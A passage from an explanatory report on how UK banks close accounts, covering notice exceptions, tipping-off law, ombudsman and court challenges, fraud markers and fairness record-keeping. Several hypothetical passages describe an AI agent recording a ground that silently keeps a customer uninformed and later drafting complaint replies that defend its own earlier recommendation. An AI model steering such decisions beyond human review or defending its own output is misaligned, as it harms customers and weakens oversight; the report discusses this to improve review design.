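One exception to the notice requirement is for abuse of staff. It applies only if the bank considers that the customer's conduct towards someone working for it amounts to an offence under public order or harassment law. Shouting once about a blocked card may not be an offence, so the reviewer needs a record of what happened. In 2023 HM Treasury wanted immediate closure only in the most serious cases, usually with a call or report to the police. The final regulations don't require a police report, and "considers" is a lower standard than "reasonably believes", the wording in the 2023 statement.

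The other exception lets the bank shorten the notice if the customer gave wrong information before or when opening the account and the bank would have refused the contract had it known the truth. The customer need not have lied, so the exception could apply if the café owner honestly gave the wrong business category. The bank would have to say so in the notice, and the owner could then dispute whether the mistake mattered.

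### How tipping off limits the letter

Under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff at a regulated firm commit an offence if they disclose that someone has made a suspicion report, or that a money laundering investigation is under way or being considered, and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The offence covers only information they learned through their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Terrorism law contains a similar offence.

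A bank can reveal a suspicion report without mentioning it. UK banks must report suspected money laundering, so a customer who is told that the bank suspects them can guess that a report exists. A customer who learns which transfers worried the bank might also warn an associate or move money held elsewhere. But the tipping-off offence does not cover every discussion of a payment, and it does not justify withholding a truthful explanation about cost.

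Under regulation 51B(4), if the notice rules conflict with another legal duty, the other duty prevails, but only "to the extent of the conflict". Suppose the café's bank filed a suspicion report, later received invoices that resolved its concerns, and now wants to close the account because the account loses money. The bank can give 90 days' notice, explain the cost and set out how to complain, without mentioning the report. HM Treasury's policy note tells providers to consider whether they can comply in full or in part when duties conflict, and explains that guidance without legal force does not override the notice rules.

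If the serious crime exception still applies, the bank can withhold the whole notice even if a partial one would have been safe, but nothing in regulation 51C forbids it from sending something anyway.

A bank can also reveal a suspicion by staying silent. If it normally gives 90 days' notice and reasons, a customer with a newer contract who gets neither can work out that one of a few exceptions probably applies. A customer who has supplied every document and has no immigration problem may correctly guess that the bank suspects them. Sending every customer the same vague letter would hide the difference, but the new rules don't allow that for newer contracts. Parliament has in effect accepted that some suspects will guess they are under suspicion in return for more openness with everyone else.

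### What customers get in five exits

The table assumes a consumer or very small business whose contract began on or after 28 April 2026.

| Exit | Minimum notice | Are reasons due? | Legal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score alone | 90 days | Yes | A score is not by itself reasonable grounds to suspect a crime |
| Uneconomic customer | 90 days | Yes, including that cost is the reason | No exception covers cost |
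| Missing documents | None if the bank cannot complete required checks; otherwise 90 days | Only if the exception does not apply | The bank must really be unable to do the checks |
| Suspected laundering | None | No | The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect a connection with serious crime |
| Abuse of staff | No fixed period, but notice without delay | Yes | The bank must consider the conduct an offence |

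The ground for closure a reviewer selects can therefore determine whether the customer is told anything. Operations staff will probably choose the letter based on the recorded ground, and a wrong template can easily remove an explanation, as happened at Coutts. If an AI agent enters "suspected financial crime" and the analyst accepts it without checking, the agent has in effect decided both to close the account and to keep the customer uninformed.

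The exception for suspected crime applies only if the bank actually has reasonable grounds, so labelling a case as suspected crime isn't enough. A bank with those grounds can withhold notice even if it is closing the account for another reason, such as cost. This gives banks a reason to classify doubtful cases as suspected crime, because doing so saves them 90 days of monitoring and writing a letter. A reviewer can guard against this by recording which exception applies and the facts that satisfy it, separately from the reason for closing the account.

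### Whether the exceptions cover too much

Many of the account closures that most need explaining appear to fall within the exceptions. Westminster Brief's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) reproduces the House of Lords debate of 5 June 2025, in which one peer called the exceptions "substantial" and warned that they could leave people unable to learn what they had supposedly done wrong. The minister replied that providers needed the exceptions to meet other legal obligations, such as those on financial crime.

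A Treasury estimate that the minister cited later in the debate supports the objection. Based on data from eight UK banks, it attributed an average of about 64% of business account closures in 2023 to suspicious activity, financial crime, due diligence or fraud. Dormancy accounted for 10%, and political exposure and other issues for less than 1%. If the exceptions covered that whole 64%, most businesses that lost an account would have no right to a reason. In *De-bunking the de-banking of customers*, a solicitor's commentary, Berg also expects the rules to make little difference where a bank justifiably closes an account because of criminal or fraudulent use.

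Changes to the 2024 draft also made it easier for banks to depart from the normal rules. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) describes three significant changes made after trade associations and firms commented on the draft. The government lowered the serious crime threshold from reasonable belief to reasonable grounds to suspect, because firms thought belief would be too hard to establish. It also added the exceptions for abuse of staff and incorrect information. The peer who criticised the exceptions had welcomed the new threshold, but apparently took it for an added safeguard.

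However, the 64% comes from banks' own records, and the regulations do not exempt everything that a bank files under financial crime. To be exempt, a bank must meet the test for the particular customer. If it drops a pawnbroker only because it considers pawnbrokers risky, it has no reasonable grounds to suspect that this pawnbroker's account was involved in a crime, so it must give 90 days' notice and an explanation. The same is true of many of the "non-specific financial crime concerns" that the FCA criticised in 2024. Customers affected by de-risking may therefore gain more from the rules than those whom a bank suspects on specific evidence.

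That answer is legally convincing but depends heavily on the bank's honesty and care, because the bank applies the test itself, usually before anyone outside the bank has seen the file. The regulations don't require it to tell a customer which exception it used, so an innocent person may not know whether to send a passport, produce an invoice or deny an accusation. A complaint can expose a mistake, but the account may have closed months earlier.

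The UK government has not promised a fixed review. In the Commons committee debate, recorded in Hansard as *Draft Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the shadow minister asked why the regulations contained no review clause. Emma Reynolds, then Economic Secretary to the Treasury, answered that the government could still review them. According to the memorandum, it will do so when it replaces the payments laws inherited from the EU. The government has since begun work on that wider framework with its *Modernising payment services consultation*.

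### What banks have done since April

Some banks have gone further than the regulations require. NatWest's *Changes to your terms* (2026) tells current account customers that from 1 October 2026 the bank will give at least 90 days' notice and explain why if it closes their account, except in "some limited situations". The letter goes to existing customers, so NatWest appears to have extended the new protection to contracts that regulation 51A would have left with two months' notice.

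Ulster Bank, part of the same group, changed its business terms slightly before the law took effect. Under *Your Business account terms and other services*, it must give 90 days' notice and a reason from 20 April, but in limited situations it can still close an account immediately without giving a reason. Santander's *Changes to your current account* sets out new terms on account closure from 28 April. The FCA has also revised its guidance for payment firms to reflect the rules, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document to reflect new rules* (2026).

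These documents show what banks have promised, but not how often banks use the exceptions or whether their explanations are good. No published ombudsman decision seems to have applied regulations 51B to 51D yet. That isn't surprising, since the customer must have opened an account after April, lost it and then taken a complaint through two stages.

The best-known closure since April probably involves an older contract. The left-wing news outlet The Canary said Lloyds had closed its account without notice or explanation and was withholding its money. Brooker (2026) reported in *The Canary halts daily print edition after two weeks* that the publisher could not pay all its staff. The Canary suspected a political motive but acknowledged that it did not know the reason. Lloyds said it does not comment on individual accounts.

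The New Arab's *The Canary’s finances thrown into uncertainty after Lloyds shuts account* (2026) reports that the outlet had banked with Lloyds for almost ten years. Regulation 51B would not apply unless the outlet had signed a new contract or Lloyds had extended the rules. The business may also be too large for the protection that micro-enterprises have against opting out. Its experience is good evidence of the harm a sudden closure can do, but it doesn't show that the new rules have failed.

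### Secrecy and explanation in the United States

American law bans banks from revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR), but the ban does not cover the transactions and documents on which the SAR is based, so a bank is fairly free to discuss those facts. FinCEN and the federal banking regulators set this out in their joint statement of 2 September 2026, after respondents to a consultation on payment fraud asked what staff could tell customers.

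A bank may therefore tell a customer that it is closing an account because of potentially fraudulent or suspicious activity. It may also warn the customer that they could be taking part in a money mule scheme, perhaps without knowing it. The customer might deduce from these facts that the bank has filed a SAR, but the agencies do not treat the facts alone as revealing one. UK law is less permissive because the offence of tipping off depends on whether a disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, so a letter that is safe in the US could be risky in the UK.

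FinCEN's rules already excluded underlying facts from the confidentiality of suspicious activity reports, so the statement mainly removes an excuse for not giving customers reasons. It does not require banks to explain anything. The agencies say it creates no new supervisory expectations and advise banks to consider communications case by case.

Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should turn this discretion into a duty. The incentives support that view. An employee who reveals a SAR may commit a crime, while one who stays silent breaks no rule, so a cautious bank will tend to explain as little as possible. A duty would also give customers a chance to correct errors the bank may not know about. The OCC and FDIC declined in April to require written reasons, but they did not decide whether such a duty would be a good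 idea.

One argument against requiring banks to give reasons is that launderers could learn from detailed letters which patterns banks notice. FinCEN also warns that revealing suspicious activity reports can alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. Those dangers justify keeping the report secret and sometimes withholding the facts during an investigation, but not withholding the reason when a bank closes an account because it is unprofitable.

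A duty could also make banks more reluctant to accept risky customers. In the Commons, the shadow minister quoted David Hamilton, a partner at the law firm Howard Kennedy, who thought that more onerous exits "may give banks pause" before taking on certain customers. Reynolds did not expect this. Neither gave figures. A sharp rise after April 2026 in the number of customers UK banks refuse on financial crime grounds would be a warning sign, though it could have other causes.

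Cost seems a weaker objection. The UK government expects the new rules to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years. Even if that whole amount were divided among only the financial crime exits by banks and building societies, it would be about £16 per exit at the 2024/25 rate. The estimate appears to cover learning the rules and updating systems, so it may leave out staff time for writing explanations and handling extra complaints. But the cost per exit would have to be much higher to outweigh the value of an explanation to a business about to lose its only account. A duty to explain, with narrow exceptions for suspected crime, therefore seems better than leaving banks to choose, provided someone checks how they use the exceptions.

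### A poor letter and a better one

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6182185* describes an August 2025 letter in which Lloyds told a customer it would close her account in two months because she had been using it outside the terms and conditions. Suppose a bank sends a similar letter to a café that opened its account in May 2026. The bank is closing the account because of the cost of monitoring it and does not suspect a crime.

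> After a review, we are closing your account because you have used it outside our terms and conditions. The account will close in 90 days. This decision is final and we cannot discuss it.

The notice period is long enough, but the reason is vague and also untrue, since the bank's real concern is cost. The owner doesn't learn how to complain either. A better letter, dated 1 September 2026, might read:

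> We will close your business account on 7 December 2026 because it costs us more to run than it earns. Deposits for wedding catering have taken your monthly receipts well above the £15,000 you told us to expect. Since May, our staff have spent nine hours checking these payments, at a cost of about £400, and you have paid us about £130 in fees. If any of this is wrong, please call us on the number above. You can also complain to our complaints team, whose details are below. If you are unhappy with our reply, or we do not reply within eight weeks, you can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

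The closing date allows a week for postal delivery on top of the 90 days. The letter gives the owner figures to dispute without describing the exact pattern that triggers an alert. It also leaves out any assurance that the bank suspects nothing, because if ordinary letters included one, a customer whose letter lacked it could guess that the bank had filed a report.

The bank could not use this letter to disguise a closure based on suspicion, because the stated reason would be false. If the serious crime exception applied, the bank could send nothing, or it could send only the closing date and the complaints details once the nominated officer had agreed that this was safe.

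## How a customer can challenge an exit

A UK customer can challenge an exit by complaining to the bank, requesting the data it holds about them, going to the Financial Ombudsman Service or suing. Complaining doesn't stop the account from closing. In September 2025 an MP asked the Treasury about accounts that banks close while the ombudsman is still considering a complaint. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the minister described the new notice rules and the ombudsman's aim of settling cases early, but did not mention pausing closures.

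For a challenge to be useful, the customer must know the case against them, and someone new must review it with access to the evidence and the power to reverse the exit in time.

| Route | Who can use it | Time limits | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the bank | Any customer | The bank has eight weeks to answer, or 15 days on notice or charges | Withdrawal of the exit, a reopened account, compensation |
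| Data access request | Living people, including sole traders, but not companies | The bank has one month, or up to three if the request is complex | A copy of the customer's personal data |
| Ombudsman | Consumers, small businesses and small charities | Usually within six months of the bank's final response | Compensation, or an order to keep or reopen the account |
| Court | Anyone | Usually six years for breach of contract and six months for discrimination | An injunction, damages or a declaration |

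### Complaining to the bank

The customer has to complain to the bank first, because the ombudsman won't take a case until the bank has had a chance to answer. A complaint is also the route most likely to save the account, since the bank can reverse its decision without anyone else's permission.

A challenge works best when the bank lacks a particular fact. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4307146*, HSBC had written several times to a business customer, Mr B, to ask for information. In October 2022 it told him it would close his account because he hadn't replied. Mr B said the letters never reached him and asked why nobody had tried email or the telephone. After he complained and sent the information, HSBC reopened the account. He said he had already had to borrow money to pay his staff.

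A customer who corrects the bank's mistake may still lose the account. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, which handles complaints in Jersey and Guernsey, dealt with a case in which NatWest had decided to close Mr R's account because it wrongly believed he lived in a high-risk country, when he had only sent money there. The bank apologised and indicated that it could reverse the decision if he proved his address. When he did, it told him the closure would go ahead unless he raised his balance to £250,000. The ombudsman upheld his complaint and awarded him £250, but he still lost the account. It is hard for a customer to challenge a bank that changes its reason like this, because they have spent the notice period answering the first one.

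An account can close before the ombudsman answers a complaint, even when the bank follows every rule. Take the café whose bank wrote on 1 September 2026 to say that its account would close on 7 December. If the owner complains on 3 September, the bank has until 29 October to reply. If the ombudsman then takes three months, its answer arrives in late January, more than seven weeks after the account closes. The owner should therefore send the evidence with the complaint and ask the bank to postpone the closing date until it has replied. *How to complain about a bank or lender*, from the housing charity Shelter, includes a template complaint letter and directs advisers to the ombudsman's technical advice desk.

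### When the same agent drafts the reply

A bank that uses an AI agent to recommend exits may also use it to draft replies to complaints. Suppose the bank in the earlier charity example had accepted its agent's recommendation to exit, and the treasurer had complained. The agent would search the same folders and could easily miss the same email about the damaged clinic. The file would also contain the agent's first narrative as the bank's official position, and the treasurer's receipts would look like an attempt to rebut it.

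The complaints handler would then get a draft reply that agreed with the recommendation, and both would be well written. Their agreement is very weak evidence that the recommendation was right, because the same system produced both from the same incomplete file. If the handler reads only the draft, the complaint has hardly been reviewed again, even though the handler is new to the case.

The agent may still be worth using, because a reply in two days leaves the customer far more of the notice period than one in eight weeks, and an agent can read a long bundle of invoices without getting tired. The bank could keep much of that benefit by having the handler first read the complaint and the source records, without the earlier narrative. An agent would then list the original findings that the new evidence contradicts, and the handler would write the decision. Switching to a different model would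 help less, because a second model can't find a document it wasn't given.

The handler also needs the power to stop the closure without asking whoever approved it. From July 2027, the AML regulation will let EU customers challenge exits, but that right would be weaker at a bank that lets the agent defend its own recommendation.

### Asking for the file

An access request shows the customer what the bank has recorded about them. The public knows about the Coutts committee's reasoning only because Farage made one. A request is free, and in *De-banking continues to rise in the UK*, the law firm Gherson recommends sending it with the complaint.

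A request for "all my data" may produce hundreds of pages of statements. It is better to ask for particular things:

- the risk score and any changes to it
- the record of what started the review
- the agent's recommendation and the sources it used
- the notes of whoever approved the exit, and the ground they recorded
- anything the bank sent to, or received from, other firms and fraud databases

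If the café owner makes the request on 3 September, the answer is due by 3 October, which leaves two months to use it. If the bank extends the deadline by the full two months, the owner gets the file four days before the account closes.

When a customer makes an access request, the bank can withhold material that would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime, and its reply may not reveal that anything is missing. A customer who finds no mention of suspicion therefore can't conclude that there was none. The request is more likely to expose a clerical mistake, such as a wrong date of birth or a miscategorised payment. The customer can then require the bank to correct it, so that the next analyst or agent doesn't rely on it. Opinions are harder to correct, because a note that an employee found a payment suspicious is an accurate record of what that person thought.

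Customers can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) if a bank responds poorly to a data request. O'Donoghue (2024) reports in *Jump in complaints to UK financial institutions* that complaints about how financial companies handle data requests rose by 15% in the year to April 2024, which observers linked to the Farage case. The ICO can make a bank hand over data but cannot restore an account.

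### What the ombudsman can see and do

If the bank rejects the complaint or misses its deadline, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service takes complaints from businesses with a turnover below £6.5 million and either fewer than 50 staff or a balance sheet below £5 million. Abby Thomas, then its chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that this covers 99% of UK businesses. Being a limited company does not affect the café's eligibility, although it does affect the café's rights under data protection law.

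An investigator looks at the case first, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. That decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, but a customer who rejects it can still sue. The FCA notes that a dedicated team handles account closures, and that the ombudsman can require a bank to keep an account open or reopen it.

The Financial Ombudsman Service says it usually considers the bank's explanation for the closure and the evidence behind it, the bank's internal policies, the notice letter, the bank's contact notes, and whether the customer could use the account during the notice period. The bank writes that explanation after the dispute has begun. If an agent drafts it, the ombudsman may be the third person to read the same narrative, after the original approver and the complaints handler. The ombudsman would have a better idea of what the bank knew if it asked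 for the agent's recommendation as it stood on the day of the decision and the approver's own notes.

Banks usually submit financial crime evidence to the ombudsman in confidence. A bank may want to keep the evidence from the customer because it identifies other people or reveals how the bank's security works. The ombudsman decides whether it is fair to rely on material that only one side has seen, and then publishes a decision that omits the material. Customers may also submit evidence in confidence.

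This arrangement lets an outsider check a suspicion that the bank could never explain in a letter, but the customer cannot answer evidence they don't know about. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues for the person excluded from the hearing. The ombudsman has no equivalent, so the investigator has to test the secret evidence on the customer's behalf while remaining neutral. The investigator can partly make up for this by asking the customer plain questions about the payments, but the customer still has to guess which answers matter.

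### Two Barclays customers

Two decisions from spring 2026, both by the ombudsman Sharon Kerrison, show how this works. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6033588*, Barclays reviewed Mr V's accounts in May 2025 and closed them immediately, when his current account held just over £10. It told him that it had followed its terms and didn't have to give a reason. Mr V suspected that the reason was a payment he had been asked about. The investigator told him that the closure had nothing to do with payments, but didn't reveal the real reason.

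Kerrison read what Barclays had supplied in confidence and wrote that she "would expect to see stronger evidence" for an immediate closure. She upheld the complaint, but concluded that Barclays would still have closed the accounts if it had given proper notice. Mr V therefore received £150 but did not get an explanation or his accounts back. She set the sum partly because he appeared to have another account elsewhere.

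The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6305528* concerns Miss T, who learned that Barclays had closed her account in November 2025 when a payment failed, a day before her wages were due. It was her main account and the only one in her own name. Her direct debits stopped, and she couldn't pay her mobile phone bill because the card had to be in her name. Barclays admitted that it should have given her two months' notice, and it offered her £200.

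Kerrison rejected the complaint despite that admission. After reading the confidential evidence, she found that Barclays had met the conditions in its terms for closing an account without notice. She left Miss T to decide whether to take the £200.

If Miss T accepted, she received £50 more than Mr V, even though he won his case and she lost hers. Neither sum looks large compared with what happened to her. She had also received two opposite answers about the same closure and couldn't tell which was right. Perhaps the bank's complaints staff hadn't seen the evidence that the ombudsman saw, or perhaps Barclays thought paying £200 would cost less than disputing the complaint. If the staff hadn't seen that evidence, the first review of her complaint failed the third test.

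The reasoning in Mr V's case explains why customers who win a challenge seldom keep their accounts. A bank with a lawful reason to end the relationship can usually do so with notice, so the remedy for too little notice is compensation. The customer has a better chance of keeping the account if the bank's reason was discriminatory or based on a factual mistake, or if the account is a basic bank account, which a bank can close only on limited grounds.

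The ombudsman considers how the bank treats the customer during the notice period. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5670216*, Nationwide gave a customer 90 days' notice but restricted his account for the whole period. A restriction like this leaves a customer who has wages to pay little better off than with no notice. The ombudsman found that the closure was fair but that Nationwide lacked sufficient grounds for the restriction.

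Under the April 2026 rules, the ombudsman will also be able to check whether a bank that gave no notice or reasons had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Mr V's case suggests that ombudsmen will sometimes find a bank's secret evidence too weak.

### How many customers complain and win

The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, up from 2,281 three years earlier, according to the Treasury Committee (2024). Businesses made 666 of them, 81% more than the year before. Complaints about what the ombudsman calls restricted account closures, which involve financial crime concerns or politically exposed people, had almost trebled since 2020/21.

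The ombudsman found for the customer in 36% of closure cases in 2023/24, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. That is still the latest uphold rate for closures. Which? reported about 4,000 closure complaints in 2024/25. The uphold rate across all financial products was 34% in 2024/25 and 30% in 2025/26, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, so the rate for closures may also have changed.

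The 36% does not mean that banks were wrong about a third of exits. Customers who complain twice probably have stronger cases than those who give up, and an upheld complaint may concern only the notice or rude staff. Thomas also pointed out, in a letter quoted in *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*, that many closure cases involve inactive accounts, incomplete checks or commercial decisions rather than financial crime.

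Very few customers take their case to the ombudsman. Even if all 4,000 complaints in 2024/25 had been about the year's 473,556 financial crime exits, fewer than one in a hundred exited customers would have complained to it. Some of the others were criminals who had good reason not to complain. But the complaint figures also exclude any innocent customer who didn't complain because they had already found another bank or didn't know the ombudsman existed.

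### Changes at the ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51% of all cases within three months in April to June 2026, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*, up from 42% in 2024/25. That is still too slow for most people facing an exit. The longer notice period announced in the UK government's *Government clamps down on unfair bank account closures* gives them more time to start a case, but many cases will still be open when the account closes. An expedited track for people about to lose their only account would help them more than a faster average.

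The Treasury also wants to change how the ombudsman decides cases. At present, it decides them by what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. Under proposals from July 2025, it would have to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm had complied with the relevant FCA rules. City AM reported that ministers wanted to stop the ombudsman from acting as a "quasi-regulator", while a group of MPs warned that the reforms threatened its independence. The Financial Ombudsman Service set out its own part in the changes in August, in *Modernising the Redress System* (2026).

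The new test could matter for closures because the FCA's standard of "reasonable and properly considered grounds" is so general that a bank might argue it is easy to meet. An ombudsman could still hold a bank to that standard, since it rests mainly on the Consumer Duty, but would have less freedom to go beyond it.

### Going to court

A court can act faster than any other outside body. In *Yasin Al-Yasin v Starling Bank Limited* (2025), a customer applied to the High Court for an injunction on the evening of 11 February 2025 and had a hearing the next day, when his accounts were due to close. One of the accounts received the disability benefits he relied on. He represented himself over an audio link, while a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) represented Starling.

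Starling looked vulnerable on notice, because its terms required two months for an ordinary closure and it had given 28 days and then another two weeks. It had cited only regulatory reasons. During the hearing, its barrister told the judge that the National Crime Agency had confirmed that a suspicious activity report about the account existed. The terms allowed immediate closure if the bank suspected criminal use, so the judge held that Starling had a complete defence to the contract claim. He refused the injunction and accepted the bank's promise to file a witness statement within 48 hours.

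Al-Yasin objected that this had come very late. He learned the case against him when the proceedings were practically over. The judgment describes no evidence about what made the account suspicious, because under the contract, the only question was whether the bank suspected him. A report is good evidence that someone had a suspicion, but not that the suspicion was reasonable. A similar customer whose contract falls under the April 2026 rules could ask the court to test whether it was reasonable.

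The judge saw little risk to the benefits, since the latest payment had already gone to Al-Yasin's daughter on his instructions. He also found no evidence that Al-Yasin had looked for another account in the previous few weeks. Meakin (2026) reports in *High Court Dismisses Injunction Application To Prevent Current Account Closure* that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in April 2026. She expects English courts to be reluctant to stop a closure that a bank can support with financial crime concerns.

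A customer who sues after the account is closed may struggle to get a trial if they have lost little money and mainly want to clear their name. Freshfields' *De-banking claim against Revolut struck out as an abuse of process* describes how Revolut closed Ildar Uzbekov's account in April 2020, mainly because media reports led it to suspect money laundering. He sued for nominal damages and a declaration that Revolut had broken its contract, but the High Court struck out the claim as an abuse of process. TLT's *Account closure claim struck out by High Court* (2024) concludes that customers in his position have very few legal claims available.

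A customer who sues the bank can occasionally get access to its file. In a 2018 case, NatWest had referred to suspicious activity reports in its defence, and the judge ordered it to let the customer see them. Allen & Overy's *Bank ordered to disclose suspicious activity reports to customer* explains that the order gave the NCA 14 days to consider its position first. The ombudsman would normally show a customer less than this, but few people can afford to sue a bank.

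| UK route | Does the customer know the case? | Does a new person look? | Can they see the evidence? | Can they reverse the exit in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank complaint | Depends on the letter | Not necessarily | Yes, if the bank gives them access | Yes |
| Access request | Often learns more, but not everything | No | Not applicable | No |
| Ombudsman | Usually not the confidential part | Yes | Yes, if the bank supplies it | Has the power, but often decides too late |
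| Court | Sometimes, and perhaps only at the hearing | Yes | Only what the parties produce | Yes, but rarely does |

### Fraud markers and the next bank

An exit can do more damage when other banks find out about it. Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention body, runs a database where members record people they believe have committed fraud. A record for misusing an account, known as a marker, normally stays there for six years. Members are not supposed to refuse someone because of a marker alone, but having one makes it much harder to open another account.

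The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5824599* concerns a customer whose account NatWest closed in May 2025 after fraudulent money arrived in it. NatWest also filed a Cifas marker against him. He said he had opened the account for savings, had never used it and was himself a victim. If a criminal had taken over the account, the marker would continue to harm the wrong person long after the closure.

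A bank needs stronger evidence to file a Cifas marker than it needs for many exits. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed fraud or another financial crime, and evidence good enough to report to the police. A bank may therefore be entitled to drop a customer it suspects but not to add them to the Cifas database. Anyone can ask Cifas for a free copy of their own record, which shows who filed the marker and why. They can then send evidence to the bank that filed it and ask for its removal. If the bank refuses, they can ask Cifas to review the entry or go to the ombudsman, which can direct the bank to remove it. Removal is often the most valuable outcome for a customer, since it lets them bank elsewhere even if the first account stays closed.

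A bank can also learn about a customer from another bank without a marker. Halifax turned Al-Yasin away in January 2025, and he accused Starling of misleading Halifax. The judge found no evidence of that, but accepted that Halifax would have seen the restriction on his Starling account while trying to switch the account. Meakin adds that a 2023 law would probably have protected Starling if it had warned Halifax directly. A customer who gets an unexplained refusal soon after an exit should ask both banks for the data they exchanged.

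American banks use two main databases of closed accounts. ChexSystems records accounts that banks closed because of suspected fraud or unpaid overdrafts, usually for five years. Early Warning Services, a company owned by large banks, keeps similar records, in some cases for seven years. Federal law treats both as consumer reporting companies, so a customer can get a free copy of their file and dispute an entry. The company then generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it cannot verify. It usually verifies an entry by asking the bank that reported it, so a wrong entry can stay on file if the bank repeats its mistake. The customer can sue if the investigation was unreasonable.

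### Why American customers rarely get the account back

An American customer can complain to the bank, though the bank need not explain the exit. The customer can also complain through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's website or to the bank's regulator, such as the OCC. These agencies pass the complaint to the bank and expect an answer. This can lead a senior employee to review a neglected case and correct an obvious error. But unlike the British ombudsman, the agencies don't decide individual contract disputes, and a complaint doesn't oblige the bank to reopen anything.

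Some states, including Florida and Tennessee, have fair-access laws that limit banks' ability to refuse service over matters such as politics or religion, and a state official may investigate complaints. These laws offer little help to a customer suspected of money laundering, who would first have to show that the suspicion was a pretext for a reason the law forbids. Banks can also argue that federal law overrides state rules on how national banks choose their customers.

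Many account agreements send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and it lets someone new hear the evidence. But the same agreements usually let the bank close an account at any time for almost any reason, which leaves the arbitrator little to decide except whether the bank returned the money. A customer who reaches court faces the same clause, along with stricter secrecy than in England. American courts don't let customers see suspicious activity reports, although they can order a bank to produce the underlying transaction records. A lawsuit can also take too long to help most people, who need to pay their rent in the meantime. The Trump cases, over accounts closed in 2021, were still unresolved in September 2026.

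### The right to another account in France and Belgium

In France, a resident who has no account and has been refused one by a bank can ask the central bank, the Banque de France, to choose a bank that must provide one. The central bank has one working day to choose once it has the paperwork, and the chosen bank has three working days to open the account after it receives the necessary documents. The account comes with basic services such as a payment card and transfers. The FCA points to the quick appeals available to French customers whose accounts face closure.

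Belgium and France both give businesses a right to a bank account, although the FCA mentions businesses only when it describes the Belgian right. In Belgium, a business that banks have turned away can apply to a public body, which designates a bank to serve it. The body can also consult the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives suspicion reports. This consultation is attractive because the person deciding may get information about the suspicion that neither the customer nor the new bank has.

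Neither system requires the original bank to reconsider. The designated bank has to carry out its own AML checks and can refuse a customer or later close the account if the law requires it, so a person under serious suspicion may still have no account. Banks may reasonably object to having to accept customers a competitor has judged too risky. A basic account may also be too limited for a business that trades abroad.

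In 2023 the FCA suggested that the UK government might consider a similar obligation for personal or business accounts. This would give the café somewhere to pay in its takings within a week or two, while its dispute with the old bank continued.

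## Checking whether exits are accurate and fair

A successful challenge corrects one exit, but neither it nor a careful review of each exit file reveals whether the bank treats one group of customers worse than others. Suppose 100 cafés at the same bank deposit similar amounts of unexplained cash, and immigrants own half of them. The bank exits 20 of the immigrants' cafés and five of the others. All 25 exit files will show unexplained cash, which is a reasonable ground for exit. Nobody had a reason to open the files of the 75 cafés that kept their accounts, but the difference in treatment appears only when someone compares those cafés with the 25 that were exited.

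Errors can stay hidden in the same way. An agent that ignores emails attached to case files might get hundreds of cases wrong, but each reviewer who noticed would see only one missing email.

### What a bank needs to record

| Record | What the bank can then check |
|---|---|
| The ground for exit, and any later change to it | Which grounds tend to collapse on a second look |
| The evidence on file that day | Whether the decision was sound on what the bank knew |
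| The agent's proposal and software version | Whether mistakes began with the agent, or with an update |
| The human decision, with the reviewer's own reasons | How often people overrule the agent, and whether they are right |
| The customer's group, such as trade or religion | Whether similar customers get different results |
| Any complaint and its result | Which mistakes customers managed to correct |

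The bank needs the same entries for customers it reviewed and kept, or it can't calculate a rate. It should also count refusals. Pawnbrokers' representatives told the FCA that working with banks had reduced closures but had not done enough about refusals of new accounts, so a count of exits alone would have shown only the improvement. Such a count also misses delayed payments. An aid worker in the Middle East, quoted in Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*, described unpaid suppliers coming to field offices and demanding their money at gunpoint.

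Staff should not be able to overwrite these entries. In *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, Brown (2026) reports that the OCC found JPMorgan employees had removed references to the political orientation of a conservative retailer from internal records, and that the bank had repeatedly turned the retailer down. An auditor who read only the edited records would have had no reason to suspect that politics played a part in those decisions.

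Religion and ethnicity are the hardest to record, because banks don't normally ask about them. UK data protection law lets a bank hold such data to monitor equal treatment, provided it doesn't use the data to make decisions about individuals. The bank would have to keep the data from the agent and case reviewers. Many customers would also decline to answer. The bank could avoid asking by guessing from surnames, but this would put some people in the wrong group.

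### The records the FCA found

Banks' records fell well short of this. The FCA's 2024 review found reasons that changed once staff checked the files by hand, large "other" categories, and files that were missing or too brief to explain the decision. Many firms also couldn't tell the FCA how many customers from a particular trade they had rejected or dropped, usually because they had never collected the data. The FCA concluded that these gaps made it harder to measure the scale of any harm.

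The review also shows that comparisons between banks can easily mislead. In 2023 the nine providers of basic bank accounts appeared to refuse very different shares of applicants, and the FCA worried that some were rejecting too many. Much of the difference came from how banks kept records and the order in which they ran checks. Some banks ran financial crime checks before letting anyone apply for a basic account, so they didn't count people who failed as refused applicants. As a result, two banks could treat the same person identically but report different refusal rates.

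The FCA now expects firms to record the reason for each refusal, suspension or closure, along with the policy they were following and any significant changes to it. The files the FCA reviewed predate the Consumer Duty, so records may have improved.

Even good records may not be enough to count unfair decisions. Nine American banks gave the OCC about 420,000 pages for its October 2026 report, including decisions on individual customers, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*. Brown reports that the OCC still couldn't determine how widespread politically motivated debanking was.

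### Why past exits make poor training data

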